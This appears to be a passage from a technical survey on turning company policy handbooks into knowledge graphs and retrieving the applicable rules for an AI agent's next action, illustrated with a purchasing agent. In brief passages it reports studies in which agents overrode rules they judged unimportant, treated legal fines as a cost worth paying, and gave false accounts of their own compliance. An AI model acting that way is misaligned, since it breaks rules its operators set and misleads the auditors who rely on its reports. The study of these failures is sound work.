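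The text doesn't settle this. The finance department may have wanted to end all special treatment in March, or it may have forgotten about the safety equipment. But the graph can reveal the problem if the January rule has an "exception to" link to the old approval rule. When someone enters the new rule, software can list the exceptions to the rule it supersedes and prompt that person to decide whether to keep each one. Until the department answers, the agent should probably ask for approval, because an unnecessary request does less harm than an unauthorised order.

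KAoS handles this kind of case automatically if the administrator wants it to. Given equal priority numbers, the more recent March rule would win. If the administrator gave the January exemption a higher number, KAoS would cut the March rule back only where the two overlap, a process its designers call harmonization. Let each rule cover a set of goods $G$ and a range of amounts $M$, with $w$ for the weaker rule and $s$ for the stronger. What remains of the weaker rule is

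$$\big[(G_w \setminus G_s) \times M_w\big] \;\cup\; \big[(G_w \cap G_s) \times (M_w \setminus M_s)\big]$$

The part before the union sign covers goods that the stronger rule doesn't mention, so goods other than safety equipment still need approval above 10,000 euros. The part after it covers safety equipment at amounts outside the exemption, so safety equipment needs approval above 20,000 euros. KAoS replaces the March rule with these two rules and keeps a pointer to the original in case a later change allows KAoS to restore it.

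In ODRL, a policy writer chooses whether permissions override prohibitions, prohibitions override permissions, or any conflict voids the entire policy. The third option is the default. It is safe for an agent only if the surrounding software forbids everything that no rule permits, because otherwise one contradiction would leave the agent with no rules.

### Checking the graph, and turning it into tools

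A program can detect some mistakes in the graph itself. W3C designed its Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL) for this. W3C currently recommends the 2017 version, and *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026) is a working draft of a new one. A "shape" defines what a node of a given type must look like. The company could write a shape that requires every rule to have exactly one start date and at least one source passage, and a validator would then report each rule that lacks either. A shape for a class also covers its subclasses, so one shape for "rule" can cover both obligations and prohibitions. But SHACL can't check whether an entry matches the handbook, so a rule would still pass if someone typed 100,000 instead of 10,000.

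In *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents*, Zhou, Butler and colleagues (2026) turn an ontology into the tools an agent uses. A language model reads the ontology and writes a function for each kind of thing the agent may create. Formal statements in the ontology become checks that these functions enforce. Comments in ordinary language are added to the tool descriptions and prompts as guidance, which the agent can disregard. The agent can change the graph only through these tools. When it tries to record a temperature, for example, the tool first checks the number and the unit. If the check fails, the tool returns an error with an explanation, and the agent tries again.

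The agent extracted chemical procedures from 30 scientific papers. Of the facts it recorded, 84.4% were correct, and it found 80.8% of the facts it should have found. When Zhou and colleagues turned off the checks and error messages, the agent recorded markedly fewer complete synthesis steps, while the accuracy of those it recorded changed less. The messages seem to have helped mainly by identifying what was still missing.

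A purchasing company could use the same approach to build an order tool that rejects any order without an approval identifier, which would make the approval rule blocking. A rule about the sequence of several steps can become a whole procedure. However, Zhou and colleagues' constraints were about well-formed chemical data, and nobody in their study was trying to get around them. They also didn't test regenerating the tools after the ontology changes, which the company would need to do on 1 March.

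### Where the translation fails

Some rules give exact measurements but leave out details that a program needs. In *ARCHER*, Anand, Tan and colleagues (2026) turn Singapore's building regulations into programs that check digital models of buildings. One rule requires a parking space to be 2.4 metres wide and 4.8 metres long but doesn't specify how to measure it. A program could read the width stored in the file, which may be out of date, or measure either the drawn outline or the smallest rectangle that fits around it. Each method is reasonable but fails on some designs, and none of the four that Anand and colleagues compare gives the right clear width when a column sticks into the space.

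The company's threshold has the same weakness. An order for 9,500 euros before a 19% sales tax costs 11,305 euros after it. Clause 4.2 doesn't specify which figure counts, or whether two orders for 6,000 euros on the same day are one commitment. An extraction program will pick some answer, and the graph will then look more definite than the handbook.

In ARCHER, building experts resolve as much of this as they can beforehand. They write each rule out as a plain sequence of decisions and label the correct result for each element of a sample building. Language models then write a checking program, run it on the sample and revise it for up to 30 rounds. Anand and colleagues tested this on ten regulations and a second set of buildings with 270 labelled elements. The score was the share of correct labels among all the elements that either the expert or the program had labelled, so elements that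 the program missed lowered it. The average score for four models rose from 47% with a single attempt and no sample to 85% with the full method. GPT-5.5 reached 98%, while a compressed version of gpt-oss-120b reached only 56%. These figures may be somewhat high, because Anand and colleagues scored the best version of the program that each run produced. The method also depends on the experts interpreting the rules correctly, which the study didn't test.

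Other conditions are clear to a person, but no available data can establish them. Suppose the handbook lets an agent skip approval "in an emergency, if no manager can be reached". The purchasing system has no field for either condition. ODRL lets an author state how software is to obtain the value a condition compares, but doesn't require it, so an author can write a condition that nobody can evaluate. ARCHER's programs have two results for such cases, in addition to pass, fail and not applicable. ALERT means the building model lacks something the check needs, or has it in an invalid form. MANUAL_CHECK means a person has to decide. A parking space 10 metres long gets a MANUAL_CHECK, because it is more likely to be a drawing error than a very large space. An agent's rules could use the same two results, so that a missing currency goes back for correction and a claimed emergency goes to a manager.

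ARCHER treats each regulation in isolation, so it doesn't model contradictions between rules or exceptions that one rule makes to another. Anand and colleagues suggest knowledge graphs as a possible remedy, but a graph can preserve an exception only if the extraction captured it.

Language models now do much of this extraction, and they make mistakes of both form and meaning. *From Instructions to ODRL Usage Policies* (2025) reports that a model struggled to write ODRL when given only the ontology. Worked examples helped, as did a correction step that checked for important properties the model had left out. *AgentODRL* (2025) scores form and meaning separately. For form, a program uses SHACL to count violations of the ODRL standard. For meaning, one language model makes a checklist from the original text, and two others check the extracted policy against that list. If the checklist leaves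 out an exception, the score for meaning won't show that the policy is missing it too.

Baldwin and Ghanavati found a subtler error. Their models sometimes put several list items into one node's description, despite instructions to give each item its own node, so questions about the full list got partial answers. If the company's handbook listed five kinds of purchase that need a legal review, and the model merged them into one node, a query that follows links could miss four of them. This error is separate from the choice of ontology, where types the model made up did at least as well as a fixed set.

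Chung and colleagues tried to measure how much of a text their graphs lose. Their system turned a text into a graph and the graph back into text, for five rounds. For the graph of rules, similarity to the original text was 0.925 after one round and 0.889 after five. They point out that a system that makes the same omission every time can still score well on this test, so they also damaged graphs on purpose by deleting links, adding false ones and corrupting fields. Similarity fell from 0.891 to 0.865 with the lightest damage and to 0.764 with the heaviest. The measure responds to damage, but so weakly that losing one exception from a long handbook would hardly change it.

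The best figures on review come from *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), a study of rules about who may use which data or equipment. After extraction, software writes each rule back as an English sentence, and a language model judges whether the source sentence states that rule. A person then checks anything doubtful against the source sentence. The researchers marked the results for 714 sentences without knowing which method had produced them. The check sent 10.5% of the sentences to review. It caught 26 of the 31 errors in the researchers' own method's output, but the other five would enter the graph unnoticed. It also wrongly flagged about one correct permission in forty.

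This check can fail to catch a missing exception. It gives its language model only the source sentence and the two before it, but in clause 4.2 the exception comes in the sentence after the rule. An extracted rule that requires approval above 10,000 euros, with no exception, would match its source sentence and probably pass. To catch such omissions, a company could search its handbook for phrases such as "unless", "except" and "does not apply", and have a person confirm that each one has an "exception to" link in the graph.

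## Finding the rules that apply to the next step

A rule in the graph helps only if software finds it before the agent acts. The example query found the approval rule because the software had identified the agent's next action as placing an order, and the ontology recorded that placing an order commits funds. If either piece of information is missing, the search can omit relevant rules or return the wrong ones.

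### Describing the coming step

A query needs to contain who is acting, what they are about to do, what they will do it to, and how things stand at that moment. For the purchase, it might look like this:

```
actor    purchasing agent, working for the facilities department
action   place order
object   office chairs, 12,000 euros, from this vendor
state    5 March, vendor on the approved list, no approval recorded
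```

Software that controls access to files and accounts uses nearly the same fields. *Cedar* (2024) describes a language for writing access rules, in which each request has a principal (whoever is acting), an action, a resource and a context.

Once the model has proposed a tool call, software can fill in all four fields without prompting the model again. The login gives the actor, the tool's name gives the action, the arguments give the goods, the amount and the vendor, and the state record gives the rest. Before the model has proposed a call, software has to guess the next action from the workflow or use the model's description of its plan. That description may not name an action in the graph, as in "I'll finish the furniture purchase now".

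A missing value can also keep a rule from applying. In Cedar, a rule applies only if its condition evaluates to true. If a rule forbids orders above some amount and the order has no amount field, the evaluation ends in an error and the rule doesn't block the order. Cedar reports which rules failed this way, and a company would be wise to treat such a report as a reason to stop the agent.

The length of a free-text query affects which rules it finds. Marcovitz (2026), in *Signals and Queries*, tested this for customer-service agents by joining pairs of conversations on different topics and searching for the rules on the second topic. A query made from the whole conversation found 55% to 58% of those rules, while scoring each user message separately and keeping each rule's best score found 70% to 74%. Both methods were set to return 30% of the irrelevant rules. A purchasing agent that has spent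 an hour comparing office chairs should therefore search with the order rather than the transcript. Marcovitz's per-message scoring has a drawback in long conversations, because a rule that has matched one message stays matched and the set of retrieved rules never shrinks.

### Four ways to search

Suppose the graph also contains an IT department rule that requires IT staff to get the IT manager's approval for orders above 5,000 euros. The purchasing agent works for facilities, so this rule doesn't apply to it.

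The simplest search looks for rules that name exactly this action. It finds the vendor rule, which governs "place order", and misses the approval rule, which governs "commit funds". Cedar's documentation shows how a rule's author can avoid this by naming a group of actions:

```
action == Action::"placeOrder"     matches only this action
action in Action::"commitFunds"    matches every action in the group
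```

The second form serves the same purpose as the "is a kind of" link, which the earlier query followed from "place order" up to the approval rule. The same query excludes the IT rule because that rule applies to other people.

Cedar handles actors and resources in a similar way, and does so without reading the whole rulebook. It stores each rule under a pair of names: the principal and the resource that the rule mentions, or "Any" if it mentions none. For a request from principal $P$ on resource $R$, which belong to the groups $h_P$ and $h_R$, Cedar looks up every pair in

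$$K = (h_P \cup \{P, \text{Any}\}) \times (h_R \cup \{R, \text{Any}\})$$

If the purchasing agent belongs to two groups and the vendor's account to one, this takes $4 \times 3 = 12$ lookups, however many rules the company has. Cedar then checks the action and conditions of the rules it finds. As long as the group memberships are right, the lookups find every rule that could apply, because any rule left out names a principal or resource that doesn't match the request.

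Similarity search doesn't need links at all. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One small model that Marcovitz tried produces 384 numbers per text. Software compares the embedding $q$ of the query with the embedding $r$ of each rule, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(q, r) = \frac{q \cdot r}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert}$$

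The software then returns either a fixed number of the closest rules or all the rules above a similarity threshold. Marcovitz compared the two methods using 36 rules and 50 simulated conversations with airline customers. A language model judged which rules were relevant at each of 254 points. When the software returned the 15 closest rules, recall was about 66%. The number of relevant rules varies during a conversation, so any fixed number is too small at some points and too large at others. With a threshold, recall reached 91% to 94%, but precision was only about 31%.

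Finally, a model can explore the graph with tools for searching nodes and following links, using what it reads to decide where to look next. This could find information that a fixed query would miss. For example, the model might open the vendor's record to check whether the order renews an approved contract. But exploration takes several model calls, and the model may take a different path each time.

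The table shows what each search would do with the 12,000-euro order. The similarity row gives only the expected result, since the actual result depends on how the rules are worded.

| Search | New approval rule | Vendor rule | Renewal exception | Old approval rule | IT department's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match on "place order" | missed | found | missed | left out | left out |
| Links up the action hierarchy | found | found | found | left out | left out |
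| Similarity of embeddings | probably found | probably found | perhaps missed | probably returned by mistake | probably returned by mistake |
| Exploration by a model | found if the model goes up to "commit funds" | found | found if it reads the approval rule's links | left out if it notices the newer rule | left out if it checks whom the rule binds |

### A test of graph search on policy questions

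Baldwin and Ghanavati also tested how well models answer questions from their graphs of AI policy documents, mentioned earlier. The documents were the EU's AI Act, a risk framework from the US standards institute NIST, and a list of security risks from OWASP, a software-security foundation. Of the 42 questions, some asked for a definition, a list or a single attribute, others required several steps of reasoning or a comparison between documents, and eight asked whether a piece of code complied with a clause.

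A router sent each question to one of two methods. In the direct method, meant for simple questions, software retrieved the five nodes most similar to the question, added the neighbours of the top three, and had a model write the answer. In the exploring method, a model could take up to seven steps to search by keyword or meaning, open nodes, list their neighbours and find paths between them.

Five models each built their own graphs, one with a formal ontology of AI risk and one with node and link types that the model made up. GPT-4.1 mini graded the answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and relevance. These are the average grades over five runs:

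| Model | No policy text | Formal ontology | Model-made ontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 4.38 | 4.56 | 4.68 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.90 | 4.19 | 4.23 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.79 | 4.25 | 4.34 |
| Nemotron 30B | 4.29 | 4.49 | 4.45 |
| Granite 4 Micro | 3.29 | 3.56 | 3.48 |

The graphs raised every model's grade, by 0.17 to 0.55 points. The largest gains came on questions that required the exact words of a policy. The model-made ontology was about as good as the formal one. It was ahead for three of the five models and slightly behind for the other two, and all the differences are small. Baldwin and Ghanavati's conclusion that it matched or beat the formal one is therefore a little too strong.

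How well exploration worked depended on the model. GPT-5 mini collected 5.9 useful nodes per question on average, and on multi-step questions and comparisons between documents it did at least as well by exploring as on the direct path. Gpt-oss-20b and Granite 4 Micro, a model with 3 billion parameters, collected only 0.5. Granite's grade on multi-step questions fell from 3.5 with no policy text to 3.4 with one graph and 3.2 with the other. Baldwin and Ghanavati suggest giving small models the direct path only. But gpt-oss-20b's grade on the same questions rose from 3.6 to above 4 although its exploration found almost nothing, perhaps because the router sent some of those questions to the direct path.

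The comparison can't show that a graph is better than plain text, because the models without a graph had no policy text. A plain search over the same documents might have raised the grades as much. Each model also built its graphs only once, and with 42 questions, a few unusual ones can shift the results.

The study also tests answers to questions, not how agents act. A question such as "What is a high-risk AI system?" contains the term to search for. But an agent about to order chairs hasn't asked about approvals, so the software has to look for the approval rule without a question to supply the term.

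### Why a search goes wrong

Links can be missing, as with the software subscription that nobody had recorded as a way to commit funds. Some rules apply only because another rule does. For instance, anyone who asks for a manager's approval might have to attach two competing quotes. Nothing in the order resembles that rule, so a similarity search will probably miss it. Marcovitz notes that a system that judges each rule separately can't find it through the first rule. A graph search can find it if the graph links the approval requirement to the rule about quotes.

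Searches can also miss relevant rules when documents use different words for related things. Baldwin and Ghanavati asked what all three documents require for unbiased training data. With the formal ontology, the answer left out OWASP's entry on data poisoning, because text about poisoning and text about bias share little vocabulary. Links between documents would help, but software had created those from similarity too. In *CA-RAG*, Kumar, Kshirsagar and Ryan (2026) added an ontology's requirements and related facts from a graph to each search query, for the task of writing long documents that had to contain certain clauses. When the search returned six passages, precision rose from 0.53 to 0.57 and recall from 0.54 to 0.60, so the expanded queries still missed much of the evidence.

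The same search method can give very different results depending on which model writes the query. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bank whose customer-service agents have to look up products, procedures and rules in 698 documents. With the same embedding search, Claude Opus 4.5 brought 57% of the necessary documents into its context, while GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning brought in only 28%. About 23% of the failures involved inefficient searches or unjustified assumptions. In one case, a user asked which account had the highest referral bonus, and many agents searched only for credit cards.

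Newer models write better queries. Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a later report from the company behind the benchmark, found that GPT-5.5 completed more tasks than GPT-5.2 with fewer searches (9.1 per task, compared with 19.4). The best agents also searched again when the situation changed, while the weakest searched only at the start. With retrieval at each step, the software repeats the search automatically, and a query built from a tool call doesn't depend on the model's wording.

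A search may also return a similar rule from the wrong department. The IT rule is about orders, amounts and managers, so its embedding will be close to the right rule's. In a graph, the "binds" link excludes it. For plain-text rules, Marcovitz instead trains a small classifier for each rule on ten messages that should trigger it and ten near misses that shouldn't. For a rule on cancelling flights, a near miss might be a request to move a flight to Thursday. With examples written by a language model, precision at over 90% recall was 32% to 34%, barely better than a similarity threshold. In a later test, Marcovitz replaced these examples with messages from the simulated conversations. Precision rose from 34% to 44% with one embedding model and from 35% to 42% with another, with nearly all the improvement coming from the near misses.

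The search can also return too many rules. At 31% precision, roughly two out of three retrieved rules don't apply. Marcovitz intends the classifiers as a first filter and promises only that they remove at least 30% of the rules, which could leave 25 of the 36. A model or another program then has to determine which of the remaining rules apply.

### What each kind of error does

When retrieval misses a prohibition, nothing in the log reveals the error. The agent orders the chairs, the vendor ships them, and the list of retrieved rules looks complete. To find the error, someone has to know which rule should have been on the list. An irrelevant rule is easier to notice. If the agent retrieves the IT rule, it may refuse to order the chairs or ask the IT manager for an unnecessary approval, and someone will probably complain. But the rule may also just take up space and distract the model from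 the rules that matter.

The effect of a miss also depends on what the system does by default. Cedar allows a request only if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it. If it misses the only rule that permits an action, it refuses the action, and a person can look into the refusal. But if it misses the rule that forbids an action while another rule permits it, the action goes ahead. Missing an exception is usually harmless. For example, the agent asks for approval to renew a contract when it didn't need approval.

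A company can measure how often its search misses rules by testing it on sample steps for which people have listed the rules that apply. A model can do this labelling much more cheaply, as in Marcovitz's test, but nobody has checked how often that model agrees with people. If the model overlooks a rule and the search does too, the test won't count it as a miss.

### How misses add up over a task

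Suppose a task has ten steps, each step needs one rule, and the search finds the right rule 88% of the time, the recall that *Governed Memory* (2026) reports for a system that selects company guidelines for agents. If the misses are independent, the chance of getting through the task without one is

$$0.88^{10} \approx 0.28$$

So about 72% of such tasks would have at least one step with its rule missing. At 95% recall, the share would be 40%. Reducing it to 10% would require a recall of about 99% at each step.

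Real misses aren't independent, because a search tends to miss the same rules every time. Take a store of 25 rules, of which the search always finds 22 and never finds the other three. Its recall is still 88% if every rule is needed equally often. If the ten steps need ten different rules, picked at random, the chance that none of them is one of the three is

$$\frac{\binom{22}{10}}{\binom{25}{10}} = \frac{15 \cdot 14 \cdot 13}{25 \cdot 24 \cdot 23} \approx 0.20$$

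If all ten steps need the same rule, the chance is 88%, and in the other 12% of tasks the agent works without that rule at every step. The 28% figure is therefore neither a best case nor a worst case.

The evidence suggests that misses cluster. In *Governed Memory*, software never found the badly written guidelines in three of five categories. In Marcovitz's test, recall averaged 93% with one embedding model, but it was 88% or lower for three of the 16 rules that came up most often. Agents also break rules repeatedly, although this has causes other than failed searches. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act on behalf of patients, 256 combinations of a model and a simulated situation led to a permission violation, and in 68% of them the violation occurred in two or more runs. None of these studies measured how misses are correlated within one task, so nobody can replace the 28%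 with a better general figure.

Because misses cluster, a second search will probably fail for the same reason as the first, unless it uses a different method or a different description of the step. If misses were independent, running a search that finds the rule 88% of the time twice would find it 98.6% of the time. Clustering also means that one added link or one rewritten rule can remove a whole cluster of misses at once.

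### Remedies and their costs

The surest way to avoid missing a rule is to give it to the agent at every step, without searching for it. In the system by Bandara and colleagues, the top layer of rules applies to every agent, and the rules for a workflow or a single agent can add to it but can't override it. The purchasing company could put its approval rule in such a layer, together with the exception for renewals. The rule would then take up space in the agent's context even when the agent is only comparing chairs. Every department will also think its own rules belong in the top layer, and if the layer keeps growing, it will eventually have the same problems as a long rulebook.

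For actions that are hard to undo, the software can search more widely by lowering the similarity threshold, following more links, or having a model judge every rule separately. In Marcovitz's test, judging 36 rules separately took 36 model calls and about 69,000 tokens per turn. The trained classifiers took one call to an embedding model and 37 microseconds of computing. A company could easily have a model judge every rule once, just before an order goes out, but doing so at each of forty steps would use almost 2.8 million tokens. Someone also has to list the hard-to-undo actions beforehand, and any action missing from the list gets only the narrower search.

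The agent can also stop when the search returns nothing. An empty result may mean that no rule applies or that the search failed, and the agent can't tell which unless the company records which actions need no rule. Stopping on an empty result also misses partial failures. The exact match on "place order" returned the vendor rule but not the approval rule, so the agent wouldn't have stopped. A better check would specify what kind of rule the search must return for each type of action, such as at least one rule about amounts for any action that spends money.

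Stopping to ask can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested an instruction to stop and ask before changing anything in an outside system or anything the user hadn't named, using 115 tasks with ambiguous requests or interdependent steps. GPT-5.4's rate of unwanted side effects fell from 18.3% to 5.2%, but its completion rate also fell, from 95.7% to 79.1%. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen 3.5 Plus completed 13 to 14 percentage points fewer tasks. An agent that stops only when its search fails would stop less often, so the drop in completed tasks should be smaller.

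### Retrieved rules against the whole policy

Retrieving rules would be unnecessary if a model did just as well with the entire rulebook in its context. Shi and colleagues came closest to testing this. They gave three models either all 698 documents, about 195,000 tokens, or a way to search them. They also tried giving the models exactly the documents each task required, which is what a perfect search would return. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed correctly by the two models that did best with all the documents in context.

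| Model | All documents in context | Search | Exactly the right documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | about 12 | 23–26 | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | about 12 | 13–16 | 33 |

GPT-5.2 did clearly better with search than with the full text, and Gemini did only slightly better. Even with the right documents, both models failed about two thirds of the tasks, so finding the rules was only part of the difficulty. Scores have risen a lot since then. On Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which uses the same bank, Qwen3.8 Max ranks first with 51.3%.

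These results may not carry over to a company handbook. Most handbooks are much shorter than 195,000 tokens, and many of the bank's documents describe products. The agents also had to find some of their tools in the documents, so a failed search could leave them unable to act. The score counts completed tasks, so it doesn't distinguish broken rules from other mistakes.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) found no such advantage in a different task, checking five confidentiality agreements against a company's policy. Models that saw only selected passages of a contract had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of at most 42.5, while models that saw the whole contract scored between 42.2 and 42.9. Passages selected by a language model almost always gave better results than passages selected by embeddings. But the study retrieved passages of the contract, not rules, and a contract is short enough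 to read in full.

*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) found that, with older models, repeating only the relevant parts of a policy before each step reduced violations more than repeating the whole policy. This favours selecting the relevant rules, although a language model selected them in this study and the agent's starting instructions included the full policy in both cases.

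None of these experiments took its rules from a knowledge graph. No published test appears to compare the same agent on the same tasks with the whole rulebook in context and with rules retrieved from a graph at each step.

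## Putting retrieved rules into the model's context

Before the purchasing agent orders its office chairs on 5 March, the search returns the approval rule, its exception and the vendor rule. Software then has to turn them into text for the model, perhaps like this:

```
RULES FOR THIS STEP
Get a manager's approval before you place this order,
  which is above 10,000 euros (handbook, clause 4.2).
  Exception: renewal of a contract a manager has already approved.
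Order only from vendors on the approved list.
```

STATE
The vendor is on the approved list.
There is no approval for this order.
```

Developers have to decide where in the context to put the retrieved rules, how to word them, whether to include reasons, and how often to send them. Published systems differ on all of these choices, and few studies vary one while keeping the rest the same.

### Where the text goes

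A retrieved rule can go in the system message, in a message sent as if from the user, or in the description of the tool it concerns. In Chen's tests, rules in a preserved system message survived compaction. But the system message is at the start of the context, so even if software rewrites it before every call, forty steps of tool results can still separate the rule from the next action. A message at the end of the conversation puts the rule right before the decision, but compaction can later rewrite it.

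*SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source framework for personal agents. When the context reaches 75% of its limit, the framework compacts it, then restores the agent's rules and open to-do items by restating them in a new user message.

The system in *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) learns rules from users' corrections and failed tool calls, and stores them in a graph. Each rule is linked to the point in an earlier task where it would have prevented a mistake. The system gives the model these rules through two channels. It presents rules that apply from the start as an invented exchange between user and model at the top of the conversation. Between tool calls, it searches the graph again, using everything the agent has done so far, and adds any newly relevant rules to the system message. Vahdat and Vaezipoor conclude that the best channel depends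 on the stage of the work and may change with the next model, but they give no figures comparing the same rule sent through different channels.

### Commands, and whether to explain them

Vahdat and Vaezipoor also argue that models follow short commands better than descriptions of past corrections. They tested this on 71 scenarios in which a user corrects an agent's work on one company and the agent must then apply the correction to another. Without memory, the agent complied 10% of the time. With raw passages from earlier sessions, about 1,700 tokens per query, it complied 55% of the time. The full system sent commands averaging 159 tokens and reached 95%.

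The 40 points can't all be attributed to the wording, because between those two versions the researchers also changed how the system stored corrections, when it delivered them and how it settled conflicts between users, and they added the rules learned from failed tool calls. In another test, on 54 scenarios, they left the original conversation in the context. Compliance was 69% with the conversation alone and 90% with the commands added. The conversation alone scored zero on scenarios where the agent had to learn from its own failed tool calls, since nobody had stated a correction there. If all ten such scenarios were among the 54, they account for roughly 15 points of the 21-point difference. The same team also built the benchmark and the scoring rubrics.

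A handbook clause that begins "staff and agents must get a manager's approval" is already close to a command, so rewording it as one helps less. Rewording can also change what a rule permits, as in Santos-Grueiro's example of a deletion rule that lost its condition. It seems safest for a person to write the command once, when the rule enters the graph, and check it against the clause.

Bandara and colleagues recommend giving a reason with each rule. They cite research finding that people comply more consistently with rules they understand. For example, their rule on large orders ends with "because high-value orders carry significant financial risk". They also advise saying what the agent should do, where possible, instead of only what it shouldn't. They didn't test either recommendation.

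Vahdat and Vaezipoor added a one-sentence justification to each rule, and compliance stayed flat or fell slightly on every model they tested. They argue that a model given a reason evaluates the rule and sometimes overrides it. For example, a purchasing agent told that large orders need approval because they are risky might decide that a large order of office chairs isn't risky and skip the approval. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) reports a related problem with agents that buy supplies under environmental law. Telling these agents the fine for a violation can lead them to treat a legal duty as a cost calculation that favours breaking the law.

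A reason might still help when a rule's wording doesn't settle a case, which is the benefit Bandara and colleagues have in mind. But for a rule with a clear threshold, the company could leave the reason out of the agent's context and keep it in the graph, where the manager who receives an approval request can read it.

### Every applicable rule, before every call

The supermarket system by Bandara and colleagues fetches every applicable rule from a rule server before each call to the model. Some rules apply to all agents, some to one workflow and some to one agent. A fourth layer contains situational rules, each with a condition that the server evaluates. For example, while a supplier disruption lasts, the server adds a rule that a person must review any change of supplier.

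The software puts these rules at the start of the system message, together with a fixed instruction to check each action against them in writing and then choose one of three outcomes:

- Proceed, if the action complies with every rule.
- Self-correct, if a changed action would comply. The model revises its plan and goes through the same reasoning again.
- Escalate, if no change would make the action acceptable, if the action is irreversible, or if the model is unsure. The agent stops and sends a person the proposed action, the rules involved and its reasoning.

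The researchers ran four scenarios ten times each, with different phrasings.

| Scenario | Right outcome | Correct runs | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read sales data | proceed | 10 of 10 | 0.4 s |
| Submit a 45,000-dollar order | escalate | 9 of 10 | 0.7 s |
| Contact an unverified supplier | self-correct | 9 of 10 | 0.9 s |
| Replace a supplier during a disruption | escalate | 10 of 10 | 0.6 s |

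The agent decided correctly in 38 of 40 runs. Bandara and colleagues stress that all 19 of its escalations were justified, but it should have escalated in 20 runs and missed one, which involved a 45,000-dollar order. In both errors, the model had the right rules and recognised the conflict but still reasoned to the wrong decision, so better retrieval wouldn't have helped.

The study ran the agent without the rules only to measure the time they add, so it can't show how much the rules improved compliance. It also didn't compare the method with an outside check on tool calls, although the paper argues that rules in the agent's reasoning work better. The large order doesn't test the 10,000-dollar threshold, because another rule already requires a person to confirm every purchase order.

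The written reasoning goes into a log for auditors, who should compare it with the tool calls. In the failed runs of *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work with a policy document in their context, the agent's own report was the least reliable evidence of what had happened. One agent described its "strict" compliance case by case and was wrong. Others ran a required check and ignored the result, or obeyed a plausible message from someone who lacked the authority to give the order.

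Giving an agent every policy works reasonably well when there are few of them. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) compared an agent that received all the policies with one that received only those for its role, on a customer-service refund task. The first agent completed 22 of 30 trials and the second completed 19, a difference too small to rank them. In a second scenario, the customer turned down the first remedy and asked for money back, and the policy required the agent to offer a credit before a refund. Both versions retrieved the policy in all 30 trials, but each recorded the credit step in only 20.

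### Only what is new

Repeated rules take up space, and *Governed Memory* describes a way to avoid repeating them. Its author, Hamed Taheri, works for Personize.ai, which runs the system for agents that do work such as writing sales emails and answering support requests. The system stores policies, guidelines and templates as separate items with descriptions, tags and embeddings. When someone adds an item, a language model writes sample requests that should lead to it and judges whether the item applies to every task.

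The system has two ways to choose items for a task. Fast routing scores each item by its similarity to the task and by shared keywords, with extra weight for items that always apply. This takes about 0.85 seconds and needs no language model. Full routing first narrows the list by similarity, then has a language model sort the remaining items into critical and supplementary. It takes two to five seconds and can pick out a single section of a long item. By default, the system chooses between the two.

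The software records which critical items it has delivered and doesn't send them again during the session, which lasts up to 24 hours. It doesn't record supplementary items, so it can still send one later if the task changes and the item becomes critical.

Taheri measured the 88% recall mentioned earlier with 25 items and 20 tasks. In the same test, 92% of the items the system selected were relevant. In a separate test, the system found well-written items 20 to 50 percentage points more often than badly written ones. That test used only five pairs of items, so its failure to find any badly written items in three categories (brand, product and support) may rest on three texts. The company tested its own product on synthetic data. The store is mainly a collection of texts with embeddings, so the results are weak evidence of how well a search that follows links would work.

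To measure the savings, Taheri counted the tokens sent in a five-step task:

| Step | Everything relevant | Only what is new |
|---|---|---|
| First sales email | 9,312 | 9,312 |
| Follow-up with prices | 6,802 | 959 |
| Support request | 2,873 | 2,873 |
| Troubleshooting | 2,698 | 1,358 |
| Closing proposal | 9,482 | 982 |
| Total | 31,167 | 15,484 |

The system sent half as much text because some steps return to an earlier subject. The closing proposal, for example, needs mostly the same guidelines as the first email.

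But the saving in text sent differs from the saving in text processed, because software normally supplies the whole context with every call, and the model processes a guideline from step 1 again at every later step. Suppose each of the five steps takes one call. If the software adds all relevant guidelines each time and leaves the old copies in place, the model processes a total of 97,265 tokens of guidelines. If it adds only new guidelines, the total is 62,713. If it replaces the previous set with the current one, the total is 31,167, because the support steps no longer include the sales guidelines. The difference in cost will be smaller, since providers often charge less for the part of a context that hasn't changed since the last call, and replacing text near the start forfeits that discount. Replacement still lets a company repeat its rules at every step without filling the context with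 copies.

### When to send a rule again

Sending a rule once makes sense only if the model can still see it later and still follows it. Taheri acknowledges that the system assumes delivered text remains relevant, and that the 24-hour limit reduces but doesn't remove the risk that this assumption is wrong. A model can also stop following a rule that is still relevant. The token test didn't check whether, at step 5, the agent still followed a guideline it had received at step 1. In another test, the system withstood all 50 attempts to get around company policy, but that test didn't vary how long ago the agent had received the policy.

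Compaction causes the most serious problem. Suppose the purchasing agent receives the approval rule at step 2, and compaction drops it at step 20. If nothing updates the delivery record, it still lists the rule as delivered. At step 25, when the agent is ready to order, the search finds the rule and the software withholds it as a duplicate. Without a delivery record, the agent would have received the rule again. Any system that sends only new rules must therefore clear its record after compaction or check whether the rule's text is still in the context.

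Dilution calls for a limit on distance. Let $n_t$ be the total number of tokens that have entered the context by step $t$, $n_r$ the total when the software last sent rule $r$, and $B$ the largest distance at which the model still follows the rule reliably. When a search returns $r$, the software should send it if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. The current version of the rule is missing from the context.
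2. The rule is too far back: $n_t - n_r > B$.
3. The coming action is hard to undo.

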